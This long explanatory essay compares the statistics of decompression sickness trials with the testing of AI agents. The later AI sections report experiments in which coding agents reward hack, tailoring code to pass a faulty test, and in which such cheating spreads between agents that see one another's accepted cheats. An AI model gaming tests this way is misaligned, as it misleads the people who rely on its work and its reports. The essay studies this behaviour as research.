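In most studies, researchers look for a PFO after a diver has had DCS. Germonpré, Lafère and colleagues (2021), in *Increased Risk of Decompression Sickness When Diving With a Right-to-Left Shunt*, tested divers first and then followed them. They injected salt water containing tiny air bubbles into a vein in the arm and listened for the bubbles in an artery in the neck. Most of the divers they analysed did not learn the result, and wore headphones playing loud music during the test so they could not hear it.

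About eight years later, 148 divers reported on 66,859 dives. Those with a shunt had 5.16 confirmed cases of DCS per 10,000 dives, and those without had 1.95. The ratio was 2.65, with a confidence interval of 1.05 to 6.72. When the researchers added possible cases, the ratio fell to 1.57 and the interval (0.71 to 3.47) included 1, which would mean no difference between the groups. Only a third of the original divers had replied, and the study had about a third of the dives its planners wanted.

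Other estimates are higher. The review *Patent Foramen Ovale Percutaneous Closure* cites a meta-analysis of four studies with an odds ratio of 5.63 (3.14 to 10.09). Another review, *SCUBA Diving in Adult Congenital Heart Disease*, puts the risk at 4.9 to 12.9 times that of divers without a PFO, depending on the size of the shunt. The meta-analysis compared people who had had DCS with people who had not, which can mislead if the cases are unusual. For example, *Persistent foramen ovale closure in divers with a history of decompression sickness* (Koopsen, Stella and colleagues, 2018) reports a PFO or a similar heart defect in 35 of 62 divers (56%), about twice the expected share, but doctors had referred these divers to a heart specialist because nothing else explained their DCS.

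A shunt can raise a diver's risk a great deal while explaining only a modest part of the variation in susceptibility among all divers. In the study by Germonpré and colleagues, 19% of divers had a shunt. If a shunt multiplied the odds of DCS by 2.65 and divers did not differ in any other lasting way, the latent ICC for DCS would be about 0.04. With an odds ratio of 5.63, it would be about 0.12. Any lasting differences in bubbling would raise the ICC further.

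The answer may also depend on the type of DCS. Koopsen and colleagues found heart defects most often in divers with skin or inner-ear symptoms. Most of the Navy cases were joint pain, which researchers think comes from bubbles in the tissues themselves, so a shunt would probably matter less. A PFO might explain the symptoms of the diver with two rashes, but Doolette and Murphy do not say whether this diver had one.

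Age is another trait that barely changes from week to week. Souday and colleagues gave 47 recreational divers the same chamber dive, and the 19 who had the most bubbles were 45 years old on average, compared with 39 for the rest. The correlation between age and bubble score was 0.33, so age accounted for about 11% of the variation. Body fat showed no clear relationship with bubbling. The study excluded anyone who had already had a decompression accident, which may have removed some of the most susceptible people.

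Twelve of the divers who bubbled readily then repeated the dive on air. Half an hour after surfacing, their median score was 2, down from 3 on the first dive. Souday and colleagues suggest the divers may have got used to the chamber. But one would expect a fall even if the divers had not changed, because they were picked for their high first scores, some of which would have been high by chance. The twelve still bubbled more than most of the original group had on its first dive, which suggests that part of the tendency was lasting.

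*Static Metabolic Bubbles as Precursors of Vascular Gas Emboli During Divers' Decompression* (Imbert, Egi and colleagues, 2019) proposes a theory that accounts for both kinds of variation. In this theory, tiny gas pockets sit on water-repellent spots in the walls of blood vessels and grow into bubbles during an ascent. The number of spots would be a long-term trait that might change with age. The number that hold gas on a given day, and the amount they hold, would depend on the diver's metabolism and recent activity. This idea fits experiments in which exercise, a sauna, vibration or breathing oxygen before a dive reduced bubbling.

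The theory is still hard to test because nobody can yet measure how many water-repellent spots a living diver has. In *Principles, concepts, and perspectives for the improvement of decompression procedures*, Imbert, Arieli and Balestra (2026) describe variation between individuals as well established, but the spots as an unproven hypothesis with some experimental support.

### Selecting resistant people

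Doolette and Murphy saw the same divers have different outcomes on different exposures. They cite a 1947 paper on altitude DCS by Gray and three co-authors as showing that this can happen. The paper, subtitled "attempts to avoid decompression sickness by selection of resistant personnel", reported on attempts to test people once and keep those who stayed well, which organisations could do if susceptibility were a fixed trait.

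How well selection works depends on the yes-or-no ICC. If a test has an average risk p and the testers reject everyone who gets DCS, the average risk of the others on the same exposure is

p × (1 − ICC)

Screening divers with one test would remove all the risk if the ICC were 1 and none if it were 0. If DCS had the same latent ICC as bubbles, the yes-or-no ICC at a 5% risk would be about 0.10, as in the earlier illustration, and screening would lower the risk only to 4.5%. With a much harsher test that made half the people ill, about 38% of those who passed would still get DCS if they repeated the exposure. The failure of selection is therefore evidence against a nearly fixed susceptibility, but it is compatible with substantial differences between people.

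### The experiment nobody has done

Doolette's imagined experiment, in which ten divers each make the same dive 100 times, came up in an argument on the diving forum. Another participant had written that a person who repeats the same dive should get fairly consistent results, since a diver either has a risk factor such as a PFO or doesn't. Doolette disagreed and called the changing outcomes in the Navy trials "incontrovertible evidence" of changing susceptibility. That claim is too strong, like the similar remark in the Divers Alert Network interview, because chance could also explain the changing outcomes.

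Doolette was more cautious about the size of the differences between divers. He wrote in the post that these surely exist, but that "we just have no idea how large" they are, or whether they matter more than the changes within a diver from day to day.

With an average risk of 5%, the 1,000 man-dives in the imagined experiment would lead to about 50 cases of DCS. If all ten divers had the same risk, each would have about five cases, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If the yes-or-no ICC were 0.10, the standard deviation would be about 7. Some divers would probably have almost no cases, while one or two might have 15 or more.

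Understandably, nobody has done this experiment. At one dive a week it would take almost two years, and it would injure volunteers about 50 times. Ten people would also be too few to show how common very susceptible or very resistant divers are.

A smaller experiment could retest people who had already had DCS on a profile. If 50 of them repeated a dive with an average risk of 5%, we would expect two or three new cases if everyone's risk were equal, and about seven if the ICC were 0.10. But this would deliberately expose people who might be especially vulnerable to DCS. The share of variation in DCS risk that comes from differences between divers remains unknown without one of these experiments or much more data on recurrence.

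### From individualized decompression to daily risk

Some researchers have nevertheless shifted their attention to changes within the diver. The National Academies slides describe "individualized decompression" as a previous paradigm that "tacitly assumes stable between-diver variability", and "day-to-day variability" as the new one. The slides do not name a speaker, but the agenda of the National Academies workshop, held online on 21 March 2024, lists Doolette as giving the talk on variability within divers.

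The new paradigm still allows for differences between divers. According to the National Academies' proceedings, *Emerging Science and Technology to Address Naval Undersea Medicine Needs* (2024), Doolette said that a decompression schedule should ideally suit the individual diver's physiology and allow for the diver being more susceptible on some days than on others. A single test at the start of a diver's career could not account for these daily changes, so a useful check would have to be done every day. The slides therefore propose looking first for things that are easy to observe and change before a dive.

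Doolette also suggested monitoring bubbles during the dive, so that the ascent could be adjusted to what was happening in the diver's body. Practical equipment for this does not exist yet. Some divers already use commercial devices to measure their bubbles after a dive and adjust the next one, but Doolette and Murphy advise against relying on the results. If a diver's bubble grade can change greatly between two identical dives in a laboratory, a lower grade after a more cautious dive at sea does not show that the extra caution lowered the grade.

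## How does diving research set risk limits from few trials?

The US Navy sets limits for its divers without knowing how much their individual risks differ. A decompression table gives everyone the same schedule, so the Navy chooses an acceptable average risk and then looks for evidence that a schedule stays within it. Its researchers test schedules on volunteers under rules for stopping early, fit statistical models to the results of many past tests, and sometimes count bubbles as a stand-in for illness.

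The US Navy accepts a risk per dive of 2% for mild DCS and 0.1% for serious DCS. Howle and colleagues trace these figures to discussions at the Naval Sea Systems Command, where participants agreed that more than two mild cases per 100 dives would hurt morale and slow operations. Other organisations have chosen different limits. US commercial operators, for example, considered 0.02 to 0.1% acceptable for the milder type of DCS and at most 0.025% for the more serious type.

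Limits this low are hard to verify by experiment. It would take 149 dives without a case to show, with 95% confidence, that a schedule's risk is below 2%, and almost 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

### The deep-stops trial

The two 170-foot schedules described earlier come from a trial of 390 man-dives, the largest test of individual schedules its researchers knew of. Doolette, Gerth and Gault (2011), in *Redistribution of decompression stop time from shallow to deep stops increases incidence*, ran the trial to find out which of two kinds of model the Navy should use for future air tables. The Navy's existing tables came from models that limit the gas dissolved in the tissues and start the stops fairly shallow. Newer models limit the number and size of bubbles instead, and start the stops deeper.

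The researchers picked a dive for which the two kinds of model gave conflicting predictions about two schedules. Both schedules had 174 minutes of stops, but the first stop was at 40 feet on one and at 70 feet on the other. A bubble model put the risk at 6.2% with shallow stops and 3.7% with deep stops. A dissolved-gas model put it at 4.4% with shallow stops and 5.9% with deep stops. The risks had to be high enough to produce some cases, but the researchers kept all four estimates below 7% to limit severe DCS.

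The researchers planned 375 man-dives on each schedule. To protect the divers, they would stop testing a schedule if they were 95% confident that its risk of decompression sickness was above 7%. They would also stop if they were 95% confident that the risk was below 3%, because a comparison of two low-risk schedules might be inconclusive. Unacceptably severe cases were another reason to stop.

The trial also had a planned test at the midpoint, after about 188 man-dives on each schedule. If the deep stops had caused significantly more DCS by then, the trial would end. A midpoint result in favour of the deep stops would not have ended it, because the Navy would change its practice only on strong evidence.

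At the midpoint of the trial, there had been 3 cases of decompression sickness in 192 man-dives with shallow stops and 11 in 198 with deep stops. Neither schedule had reached a rejection limit. By the binomial formula, the 7% limit would have required about 21 cases in 198 man-dives, and the 3% limit no more than one case in 192. But the difference between the schedules was statistically significant. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would split the 14 cases at least this unevenly about 3% of the time, so the researchers ended the trial.

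The researchers later reclassified one of the deep-stop cases as not DCS because the symptoms had begun 27 hours after the diver surfaced. That left 10 cases in 198 dives and raised the p-value to just under 5%, the usual cutoff for statistical significance. With one fewer case, it would have been about 8%.

The trial gives better evidence about which schedule is worse than about how risky either one is. The 95% confidence intervals for the risk run from about 0.3% to 4.5% for the shallow stops and from about 2.5% to 9% for the deep stops. This was enough for the Navy's decision, since the deep stops had to be clearly safer to justify a change, and 10 cases after deep stops against 3 after shallow stops made that very unlikely. The divers and doctors knew which schedule was being used, which could have influenced the diagnoses. Bubble grades, which the researchers considered free of this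 bias, were also higher after the deep stops.

### What stopping rules can miss

A stopping rule limits harm to volunteers, but a dangerous dive profile can easily pass a small trial. In the helium-oxygen trial reported in *Development and Validation of 1.3 ATA PO2-in-He Decompression Tables*, Gerth and Johnson (2002) would reject a profile once they could be 95% confident that its risk of decompression sickness was above 4%. For example, they would reject it after 3 cases in 10 to 21 man-dives, or 8 in 84 to 101. A single serious case would also be enough. They simulated many trials without the serious-case rule to see how often the case limits would reject a profile that was too risky.

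| Man-dives in the trial | Chance of rejection if the true risk is 5% | Chance of rejection if the true risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4% | 21% |
| 64 | 17% | 70% |
| 228 | 34% | 98.6% |
| 300 | 39% | 99.7% |

The researchers could not run hundreds of man-dives on every profile, so they planned eight on each of 37 profiles and combined the results. This gave them the statistical power of a single trial of about 300 man-dives, but only if all the profiles were about equally risky. One high-risk profile could have gone unnoticed, because eight man-dives at a 10% risk of decompression sickness have a 43% chance of producing no cases.

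An average rate of decompression sickness (DCS) can obscure differences between dive schedules. The review *Physiological monitoring to prevent diving disorders* cites an analysis of operational Navy dives from 1971 to 1978 in which about 1.3% of all dives led to DCS, but up to 4.8% did on some schedules.

Researchers can also design a stopping rule around a particular decision. Doolette, Gault and Gerth (2015), in *Decompression from He-N2-O2 (trimix) bounce dives is not more efficient*, tested whether adding nitrogen to a helium-oxygen mixture (heliox) would allow shorter ascents. They planned up to 100 man-dives with each gas, and would stop if the gases differed by two cases within 55 man-dives each or by three within 100. The trial ended with no cases in 50 man-dives on heliox and two in 46 on trimix.

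This is weak evidence that trimix is more dangerous, because if the gases were equally risky, both cases would occur on trimix dives 23% of the time. But the Navy only needed to know whether trimix was enough of an improvement to justify switching. In the researchers' simulations, their rules wrongly favoured trimix less than 3% of the time.

### No cases in 96 dives

One of the profiles that Doolette and Murphy analysed, an air dive to 40 metres for 20 minutes, led to no DCS in 96 man-dives. The zero-failure bound for this result is

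p = 1 − 0.05^(1/96) = 3.1%

This is a one-sided bound, so the entire 5% chance of error is on the side of underestimating the risk. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be 3.8%. Either way, 96 dives without a case do not show that the profile meets the Navy's 2% limit for mild DCS, because a profile with a true risk of exactly 2% would produce the same result 14% of the time. The result is even weaker evidence about serious DCS, for which the accepted risk is about a thirtieth of the one-sided bound.

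The calculation also treats the 96 man-dives as independent, but 32 divers who repeated the profile made 71 of them, so at most 57 people took part.

### Combining hundreds of profiles

Most profiles in the Navy's records have far fewer dives than this. *Statistically Based Decompression Tables VIII* (Parker, Survanshi and colleagues, 1992) used results from 2,383 man-dives spread over 799 profiles, or about three dives each. Three dives without decompression sickness on one profile only show that its risk is below 63%. To learn more from the data, the researchers assumed that one equation relates the profile to the risk on every dive.

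Their best model, LE1, treats the body as a few imaginary compartments that take up and release gas at different speeds. A compartment adds to the risk while its gas pressure is above the surrounding pressure, or in some versions, above it by a set margin. The risk builds faster when the excess is larger relative to the surrounding pressure.

Let r(t) be the total rate at which DCS arises at time t in a diver who is still well. Over a very short time dt, the diver has a chance of r(t) dt of getting DCS and a chance of 1 − r(t) dt of staying well. Multiplying the chances of staying well over the whole dive and the hours after it gives exp(−R), where R is the accumulated risk, or the integral of r(t) over that time. The probability of DCS is then

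P = 1 − exp(−R)

When the accumulated risk R is small, the probability P is almost the same as R. For example, an R of 0.02 gives a P of 1.98%. As R grows, P levels off and never passes 100%. An R of 1 gives a P of 63%.

The speeds of the compartments and their weights in the total are unknown, so the researchers estimated them by maximum likelihood. For any choice of values, the model gives the probability that each man-dive would end the way it did, which is P if the diver got DCS and 1 − P if not. (The model also uses the time when symptoms began.) The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the dives, and a computer searches for the values that maximize it.

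Researchers also use likelihood to decide how complicated the model should be. When Parker and colleagues added one parameter that let a compartment release gas more slowly, the likelihood became nearly 6,000 times as large, far more than would be expected by chance if the parameter were useless. They left out several other additions because they made so little difference.

The data contained 131 cases of DCS, and the model reproduced their overall pattern well. But in the group of dives with the lowest predicted risk, it predicted about 30% too few cases. This is a concern because limits for routine diving depend on accuracy at low risks.

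Predictions for unfamiliar dives could be much less accurate. One version of LE1 had an extra compartment that mattered for only 17 of the man-dives in the data. When applied to 24 long dives not used to fit it, this version predicted 23.9 cases, several times as many as occurred.

Van Liew and Flynn (2004), in *Probability of Decompression Sickness in No-Stop Air Diving*, had a similar problem with a model based on 2,037 dives without decompression stops. For short, deep dives, the model's limits allowed more time at depth than those of the navies they examined, and some cases of decompression sickness in its data occurred within its limits. They recommended basing the limits for those dives on judgement.

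### Testing the predictions on new dives

A stricter check is to plan new dives with a model and then count the cases. The helium-oxygen trial with 37 profiles tested a relative of LE1 that handles several gases in this way. Johnson and Gerth (2001), in *1.3 ATA PO2-in-He Decompression Tables for MK 16 MOD 1 Diving*, report 6 cases in 299 man-dives. That rate of 2.0% is close to the target of 2.3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.74% to 4.32%, so the true average risk could be about a third of the target or nearly twice the target.

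The count also depends on which cases doctors diagnose as DCS. It leaves out a diver who lost consciousness within half an hour of surfacing, because the diagnosis was arterial gas embolism (gas bubbles in the arteries). All six counted cases were Type II, traditionally the more serious type, although five mainly involved fatigue and reduced alertness. If all six counted as serious, the rate would be 20 times the accepted 0.1%.

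Howle and colleagues tried to estimate the risks of mild and serious DCS together, using 3,322 dives with 190 cases. Of these cases, 38 were serious by the traditional definition and 20 by a narrower one. There were too few serious cases to fit a separate model, so they added one parameter that ties the risk of serious DCS to the risk of mild DCS. With the narrower definition, about 89% of the total predicted risk was mild and 11% serious. A dive that just meets the 2% limit for mild DCS would have a risk of serious DCS of about 0.24%, more than twice the accepted level. This estimate assumes that the ratio of serious to mild risk is nearly the same on every low-risk dive, whatever its depth and length.

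### Why the models have no individual divers

These models calculate risk from the dive alone, so two people who make the same dive get the same probability. One likely reason is the way the Navy keeps its data. A sample heading from its decompression database, reproduced by Van Liew and Flynn, gives the depth and timing of the dive, the breathing gas, the number of people, the outcome and when symptoms began, but does not identify the diver. Without that information, nobody can tell which dives were made by the same person, so the results can only be used to estimate the average risk.

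An average is also what a table needs if any qualified diver may use it. Leaving out individual differences does little harm to that average when the risk is low. Suppose each diver's accumulated risk is R multiplied by a personal factor, and that these factors have a mean of 1 and a variance of v. For small R, the average probability of DCS is approximately

R − (1 + v) × R²/2

The spread appears only in the second term, which is tiny when R is small. When v is 1, the standard deviation of divers' risks is as large as their mean, but if R is 0.02, the average is still 1.96%, compared with 1.98% when everyone is alike. A model can therefore predict the number of cases in a large group accurately and still be badly wrong about a particular diver.

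*Physiological monitoring to prevent diving disorders* calls this "uniform approach" one of the major issues with any decompression table. It lists water temperature, work rate and pre-existing conditions among the factors that raise a person's risk. The first two are features of the dive, so a table could allow for them without knowing who was diving.

### Bubbles as a stand-in for illness

Bubble grades can show a difference between schedules more clearly than a few cases of DCS. In the deep-stops trial, the median of the divers' highest bubble grades was 3 after deep stops and 2 after shallow stops. A difference this large would arise by chance with a probability below 0.0001, compared with nearly 0.05 for the difference in DCS. A trial can reliably detect a difference of one grade with about 50 people if each person dives both schedules.

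For bubbles to replace DCS as the outcome of a trial, they must meet two conditions. Higher grades have to go with a higher risk of DCS. And once the grade is known, the profile should make no further difference:

P(DCS, given grade and profile) = P(DCS, given grade)

In *Venous gas emboli detected by two-dimensional echocardiography are an imperfect surrogate endpoint*, Doolette (2016) tested both conditions on 868 man-dives from ten profiles. Bubble grades met the first condition. DCS was most common at grade 3, where it followed 7% of dives. But bubble grades failed the second condition in most comparisons. On one profile, 22% of man-dives ended in DCS. Bubble grades could not have predicted this, because even if every diver on the profile had grade 3 bubbles, the predicted rate would be only about 7%.

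Doolette also estimated that bubble grades could explain 7% of the difference in DCS risk between a group of riskier profiles and a group of safer ones, and 23% of the difference between the two deep-stops schedules. The second figure is based on only about a dozen cases. A clear difference in grades can therefore suggest which of two schedules is riskier, but not by how much, and schedules with similar grades may still differ in risk.

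Even the highest bubble grade is a poor predictor of DCS in an individual diver. In data that Doolette and Murphy cite, DCS followed it only 5 to 13% of the time. Most divers treated because of that grade would not need treatment. For those who did, treatment would often come too late, since about half of DCS cases after long dives begin before bubble grades typically peak.

### Counting dives instead of divers

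The 390 man-dives in the deep-stops trial came from 81 divers. Fourteen dived once, and the other 67 dived 2 to 17 times. The researchers still treated the man-dives as 390 independent results in their statistical test.

Doolette and Murphy explain why the Navy's researchers treat repeat dives by the same person as statistically independent. The change in repeat divers' outcomes was taken as evidence that their susceptibility changes, and used "to justify relaxing the typical definition of statistical independence". The choice is also expedient, they say, because a trial with hundreds of man-dives is impractical unless volunteers dive more than once. They think the large variation in each diver's bubble grades further supports the practice.

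The practical reason is good, but the statistical argument is wrong. Two dives by the same person are independent only if the ICC is zero. A diver whose risk varies from day to day can still be at higher risk on average than other divers, so variation within divers lowers the ICC without bringing it to zero. Doolette and Murphy's own estimate for bubbles is 0.33.

Spacing the dives out does not solve this problem either. In the trimix trial, divers also made a practice dive or an earlier test dive 3 to 10 days before each test dive, so that they would all be similarly used to pressure. Such precautions limit the effect of one dive on the next, but not the effect of lasting traits such as a large PFO.

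Navy researchers cite the variation in divers' outcomes as a reason to ignore who made which dive, rather than giving each diver a separate failure rate. This makes their practice an awkward precedent for AI testing.

Repeat divers can matter less in a trial that compares two schedules than in one that estimates the risk of a single profile. Most of the repeat divers in the deep-stops trial dived each schedule about equally often. An unusually susceptible diver would have tended to add cases to both sides, so the comparison may have suffered little. A single-profile trial has no second schedule to balance such differences, so the 96 clean dives could partly reflect a few resistant divers who came back several times. If repeat dives by the same person added no information, the bound would rise from 3.1% to at least 5.1%. The true correction is probably much smaller, since the yes-or-no ICC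 for a rare illness is likely to be low.

Keeping divers out after DCS can also bias a trial's risk estimate. In the deep-stops trial, a diver who got DCS could not dive again until a doctor allowed it, typically 7 or 28 days after the symptoms had gone. If some divers are consistently more susceptible, they will miss more of the later dives, and the trial will underestimate the average risk across all its divers.

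## What in an AI deployment corresponds to a diver?

The Navy's researchers chose to ignore which diver made each dive. An AI tester faces a similar choice, but must first decide what counts as a diver. The obvious candidates are the copies of a model that a company runs and the deployment instances in which people use it.

### Copies of a model

A widely used AI model runs as many copies at once. They all have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to an input. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) points out that a copy also has no memory from one call to the next. If an agent seems to remember something, the software around the model has put it into the input again.

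*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains why copies that receive the same input can still give different answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program called a decoder usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. In the paper's invented example, a customer-service agent has a 64% chance of looking up the order, 20% of passing the case to a person, 14% of asking a question and 2% of refusing the request. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so a single unlikely draw can change the rest of the run.

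The draws come from a deterministic formula whose output looks random. If two copies of a model start the formula from the same value and nothing else differs, they make the same first draw and pick the same token. Their inputs for the next step are then identical, as are those for every later step, so they produce the same text. Hydari and Iqbal supply a program that demonstrates this with two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small early language model.

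If refusing the request counts as a failure, every copy has the same failure rate of 1.9%. When each copy makes ten runs, about one copy in six will fail at least once, but those copies will be no more likely than the others to fail again. The ICC between copies is zero, as it would be for divers who all had the same risk. Changing the decoder's settings would alter the rate for all copies together, so it is more like changing the dive profile than changing the diver. In the same example, the temperature setting, which controls how strongly the decoder favours likely tokens, can move the chance of a refusal from 0.1% to 7.9%.

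Outputs can vary even without random draws. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this order can depend on which other requests the server is processing. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one scores higher. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in a paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), considers changing server load the main reason the same request gets different answers.

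Server load changes from moment to moment, but other differences in how a model is served can last. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software that runs the model changed. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reviews work reporting that the number and type of processors can also affect a model's accuracy. A copy whose server permanently differs from the others could therefore have its own failure rate. Copies are equivalent only if the company serves them in the same way, and outside testers usually cannot see whether it does.

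### Deployment instances

Deployment instances of the same model can have lasting differences in failure rate because their inputs differ. The same is true of ordinary software. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, notes that a fault in an unchanging program appears every time the program receives the same input in the same state. Two people can run the same program and have different failure rates because one of them more often enters inputs that trigger the fault.

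Engineers call the mix of inputs in someone's use an operational profile. Suppose the system fails on input x with probability p(x), and that this input makes up a share w(x) of a user's requests. The user's failure rate is then

p = sum over all inputs x of w(x) × p(x)

Zhao gives this formula for programs that either always fail or never fail on a given input, but it also holds when a program fails on an input only some of the time. If an AI system fails on 20% of requests that involve two currencies and on no others, a shop where one request in 100 involves two currencies has a failure rate of 0.2%. A travel agency where a quarter of requests do has a failure rate of 5%. The agency's rate will stay higher for as long as its business stays the same.

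In this example p(x) is the same for both businesses, and only the mix of requests differs. A diver who goes to 52 metres every weekend will get DCS more often than one who stays at 10 metres, even if their bodies are equally susceptible. The Navy instead held the dive constant and looked for differences between people. A difference in task difficulty between deployment instances is more like a difference between dives than a difference between divers' bodies.

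Two models attempting the same task are a closer match for two divers. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) separates three reasons why a coding agent may fail to repair software. The problem may be hard for most models, the model may be weak on most problems, or the model may have had a bad run on a problem it can solve on other attempts. In diving terms, these are a risky profile, a susceptible diver and bad luck. Some models may also suit particular problems better, just as some divers may tolerate particular profiles better. But a tester estimating the risk of one AI system has only one model, so differences between models do not apply. The lasting differences that remain come from the inputs and the software around the model.

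### The same protocol with unrecorded differences

The comparison with divers works better when "identical conditions" means that the tester followed the same protocol each time. Divers on the same Navy profile still differed in body and recent history. Likewise, an AI tester can give every instance the same task and prompt while other things vary without being recorded.

Saved memory is one example. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) examines coding agents that carry notes from earlier work on the same software. It includes 76 tasks that an agent had solved in all three of its runs without memory. When agents attempted these tasks with one of five memory systems, the paper found 115 failed runs in which the memory had visibly led to the wrong decision, often because the agent followed an old solution that did not fit the new task.

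The harness, the software that runs an agent's steps and connects it to its tools, can also affect how often the agent fails. In *ProbeAgent* (2026), the model Sonnet 5 had 105 failures under one harness and 30 to 40 under each of three others. It also timed out on 46% of runs under the first harness and 12 to 13% under the others. The test generator adapted the tests as it went, so the tasks were not exactly the same for each harness, and the numbers are only a rough guide to the harness's effect.

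One sentence in an agent's instructions can greatly change how often it cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Vaid told them not to cheat by tailoring their code to the test, and to report the problem if they could not complete the task. When Vaid added a sentence saying that the system would label code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. The agents without the sentence also had access to an empty shared team record. If some companies' instructions contained such a sentence and others' did not, a tester who recorded only the task would see unexplained, lasting differences in failure rate between instances.

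The table lists the main sources of variation that Hydari and Iqbal describe, along with users' habits and the model's weights. The diving counterparts are approximate.

| Source | How long a difference lasts | Rough counterpart in diving |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | One run | Chance |
| Server load | Moments | A passing bodily state |
| Live websites and databases | Minutes to months | Water conditions |
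| Saved memory | Until someone edits or clears it | Effects of earlier dives |
| Harness and tools | Until someone updates them | Diving equipment |
| A user's usual requests | Often months or longer | The dives a person tends to make |
| Model weights | The same for all instances until the next version | None, unless all divers had the same body |

Only the longer-lasting sources of variation can make failure rates differ between instances. Changes in server load or to a website add to the variation within an instance, much as a diver's condition on the day does.

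Better records would change what counts as a diver in this comparison. A PFO remains a feature of the diver's body after a doctor finds it, but a saved memory that explains an agent's failures is an input, so a tester who knows about it can include it in the description of the conditions. With a complete record, a tester could describe every instance as a profile, leaving only chance variation. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the full input to the model, each tool's response and every retry, because the final answer often doesn't show where two runs diverged.

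The ICC and beta-binomial formulas apply whether a lasting difference comes from a heart defect, a memory file or a difficult task.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A tester can reset an AI instance and run it 100 times, but nobody has done the equivalent experiment with divers. Wiedmann and colleagues made 8,640 runs in their main experiments, about ten times the number of man-dives in Doolette and Murphy's study. If one instance fails in 5 of 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 1.6% to 11.3%. No diver's risk on a given profile is known nearly that well. Testers can measure between-unit variation directly, so they have little reason to borrow an estimate of it from diving.

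Shi and Assunção use an invented example to show what a second run can add. An agent fails 10% of the time on half of the problems, which are easy, and 90% of the time on the other half, which are hard. After one failed run, nobody can be sure whether the problem was hard or the run was unlucky. But 90% of the failures are on hard problems, so a second attempt at a failed problem succeeds only 18% of the time. If every problem had the same 50% failure rate, the second attempt would succeed half the time. The ICC in this example is 0.64.

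To reset an instance properly, the tester has to restore its memory and files and, if the agent uses a live website or database, replace that with a saved copy. Zhao warns that dependence between tests can make 2,000 results much less informative than 2,000 independent ones. But freezing everything means that the runs measure the failure rate only under those exact conditions, without the changes the instance would meet in use.

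A flaw in a model's weights is present in every instance of the model. This risk has no close parallel among divers, since one diver's PFO does not give anyone else a PFO. In an astronomy test by Wiedmann and colleagues, the underlying model could answer about 97% of the questions correctly by itself. The agents had access to a specialist model that scored only 67%, used it in 99.8% of runs, and averaged about 69%. This happened across hundreds of configurations and three sizes of model from the same family, so testing more configurations would have shown the same mistake.

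A test of many instances can be badly misleading if something triggers a shared flaw in all of them at once. Suppose all instances use a website that, on one day in ten, displays text that makes every instance fail, and they never fail on other days. The average failure rate is 10%. A tester who picks a day at random and runs 60 instances once each has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and would then calculate an upper bound of 4.9% on the failure rate. If failures were independent, with the same average rate, the chance of seeing none would be only 0.2%. In diving, a contaminated gas supply could similarly harm a whole group, but it would not reach divers elsewhere.

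Running more instances of a model raises the chance of a failure even if they fail independently. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a deployment in which many instances of one model make decisions at the same time. The chance that at least one of them breaks a rule is roughly the chance for a single instance multiplied by the number of instances, as long as the result is small. If 1,000 instances each have a one in 10,000 chance of breaking a rule per decision, the chance that at least one does is 9.5% each time they all make a decision.

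AI deployments also differ from dive trials in that some users try to cause failures. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM programs in which about a third of the observed faults would each appear, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Such a fault hardly affects the failure rate in ordinary use, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it repeatedly and tell other people how to do the same. A failure rate estimated from ordinary requests is therefore a poor guide to the risk from hostile users, and Zhao treats security separately from reliability.

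### Agents that influence one another

One agent's behaviour can change another's, whereas divers do not catch DCS from each other. Vaid tested this with the faulty programming problems in 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The other 191 agents all used the same model, and each could see the code its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round.

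Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but was only 12% after three rounds when they posted warnings that the test was faulty. The problem also mattered, since none of the 3,055 submissions on a second problem involved cheating.

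Agents and their neighbours were working on the same problem and may have cheated for the same reason, so the 44% and 2% do not measure influence by themselves. Vaid's other experiments are stronger evidence because they controlled what each agent saw. In one, adding a single accepted cheat to the team's record raised the share of gpt-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated in 84 runs with an accepted cheat in view. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is unclear how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary use.

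Agents that see each other's work do not provide independent results, so testing a network of 256 agents provides less information than 256 separate runs. Testing agents alone also may not predict how they behave in a team. In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

Vaid also tested whether the influence lasts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the difference therefore disappeared when a new conversation began. An experience can temporarily change an agent's failure rate without changing its weights, but a tester can erase that experience, unlike a diver's history.

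### What an analogy can establish

Philosophers have proposed standards for judging when a similarity between two things supports a conclusion about one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reviews those of Mary Hesse and Paul Bartha, among others. Hesse required observable similarities, a causal link between those similarities and the feature being inferred, and no essential difference in the properties and causes involved. Bartha requires a clear connection between the known similarities and the inferred feature in the familiar case, and no critical difference that would prevent the same connection in the new case.

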